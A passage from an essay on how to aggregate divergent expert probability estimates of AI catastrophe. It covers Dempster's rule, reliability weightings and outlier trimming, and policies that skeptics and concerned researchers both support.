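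For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N).

Lohn uses these definitions to show that two groups could differ 250-fold on probability and still agree on the evidence for catastrophe:

| | C | N | I | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
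| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned researchers | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. The probabilities match the starting medians in the adversarial collaboration, but the other figures are invented, because nobody asked the participants for them. Asking would be worthwhile, since readers can't tell from an average of 0.1% and 25% what kind of disagreement produced it.

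Lohn's brief describes a way to combine two experts' estimates called Dempster's rule, which multiplies each of one expert's shares by each of the other's. The products of C with C and of C with I count toward the combined C. The combined N is calculated the same way, and the product of I with I counts as ignorance. The rule discards the products of one expert's C with the other's N, because the two contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total 100%.

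Before combining the experts' estimates, the analyst can move part of an expert's certainty into ignorance to allow for unreliability. For example, if the analyst rates an expert as 30% reliable, a C of 20% and an N of 80% become a C of 6%, an N of 24% and an I of 70%.

Suppose a skeptic at 1% and a concerned researcher at 20% both claim to have no ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives:

| Skeptic's reliability | Concerned researcher's reliability | Belief | Plausibility |
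|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 4.5% | 54% |
| 30% | 90% | 13% | 21% |

Belief in catastrophe varies almost tenfold depending on whom the analyst trusts, so the reliability ratings act much like weights. An analyst who trusted both experts completely would get 0.25%, which is lower than either estimate, because the rule treats each expert's estimate as independent evidence against catastrophe. Skeptics and concerned researchers share most of their evidence, so the rule doesn't suit them well. Lohn acknowledges that results can vary with the rule and are sometimes paradoxical, and that experts' answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

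### Who sets the limits

An aggregator who publishes several weightings has to decide which are defensible. A skeptical aggregator might try weights of 5% to 20% for the concerned researchers in the first table and find that the average never reaches 5%. A concerned aggregator might try weights of 25% to 75% and find that the average always exceeds 5%. Both could truthfully say that their conclusion held under every weighting they tried.

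Rules for dropping outliers raise the same problem. If nine panelists say 1% and one says 20%, dropping the highest and lowest estimates removes the only concerned panelist and lowers the average from 2.9% to 1%. If nine say 20% and one says 1%, the same rule removes the only skeptic. Reporting the middle half of the estimates doesn't avoid the choice either. In the XPT, that range ran from 0.25% to 12% for AI experts, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

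People who decline to give a probability can still favor one side. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who takes such estimates seriously should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts. They also examine only reasons the estimates might be too high, because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable view of government power, but in practice it favors the policies that low estimates would support.

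A government that sees a range of 1% to 20% still has to adopt the safety measure or not. If it uses the 5% threshold and ordinary averaging, adopting the measure implies a weight of at least 21% on the concerned researchers, and rejecting it implies less. Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence will probably arrive before the danger does, but the two sides disagree about how soon the danger could arrive. (A government might also reject the measure because it violates someone's rights, and that wouldn't imply any weighting.)

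People can also draw opposite policy conclusions from ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason not to restrict AI development, while Lohn says it could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures that motivate more aggressive action.

### Policies that hold under every weighting

Some policies make sense whichever experts are right. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration told Rosenberg and colleagues, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. The skeptics' median was only 0.12%, so these remarks don't show that they would support every measure justified at 1%. But many skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high.

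Two groups that disagree deeply about AI's future have found policies they both support. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, while the scenario *AI 2027* predicts that it will transform the world within a decade. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both groups agree that AI developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems, and that governments should build up their own technical expertise. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they don't want current AI systems to have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

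The two sides could support the same program and still want very different budgets for it. If the program removes a tenth of the risk, it does 20 times as much good when the risk is 20% as when it is 1%.

The search for such policies can also favor one side. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible," which excludes any policy that helps only if the risk is higher. One commenter on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their own proposals don't always meet that standard. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends cautiously promoting competition, including through open releases of AI models, but acknowledges that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the *AI 2027* team, disputes several beliefs behind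 their approach, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it sufficiently without aligning it.

Publishing a table of weightings is worthwhile even if nobody can choose its limits neutrally. A skeptic who rejects the government's decision can see whether the disagreement is about the experts' estimates, their weights or the 5% threshold. Readers can also add a row that the aggregator left out. Some people will quote only the row they like, as they already do with surveys, but others can see from the table which weighting they chose and ask them to defend it.
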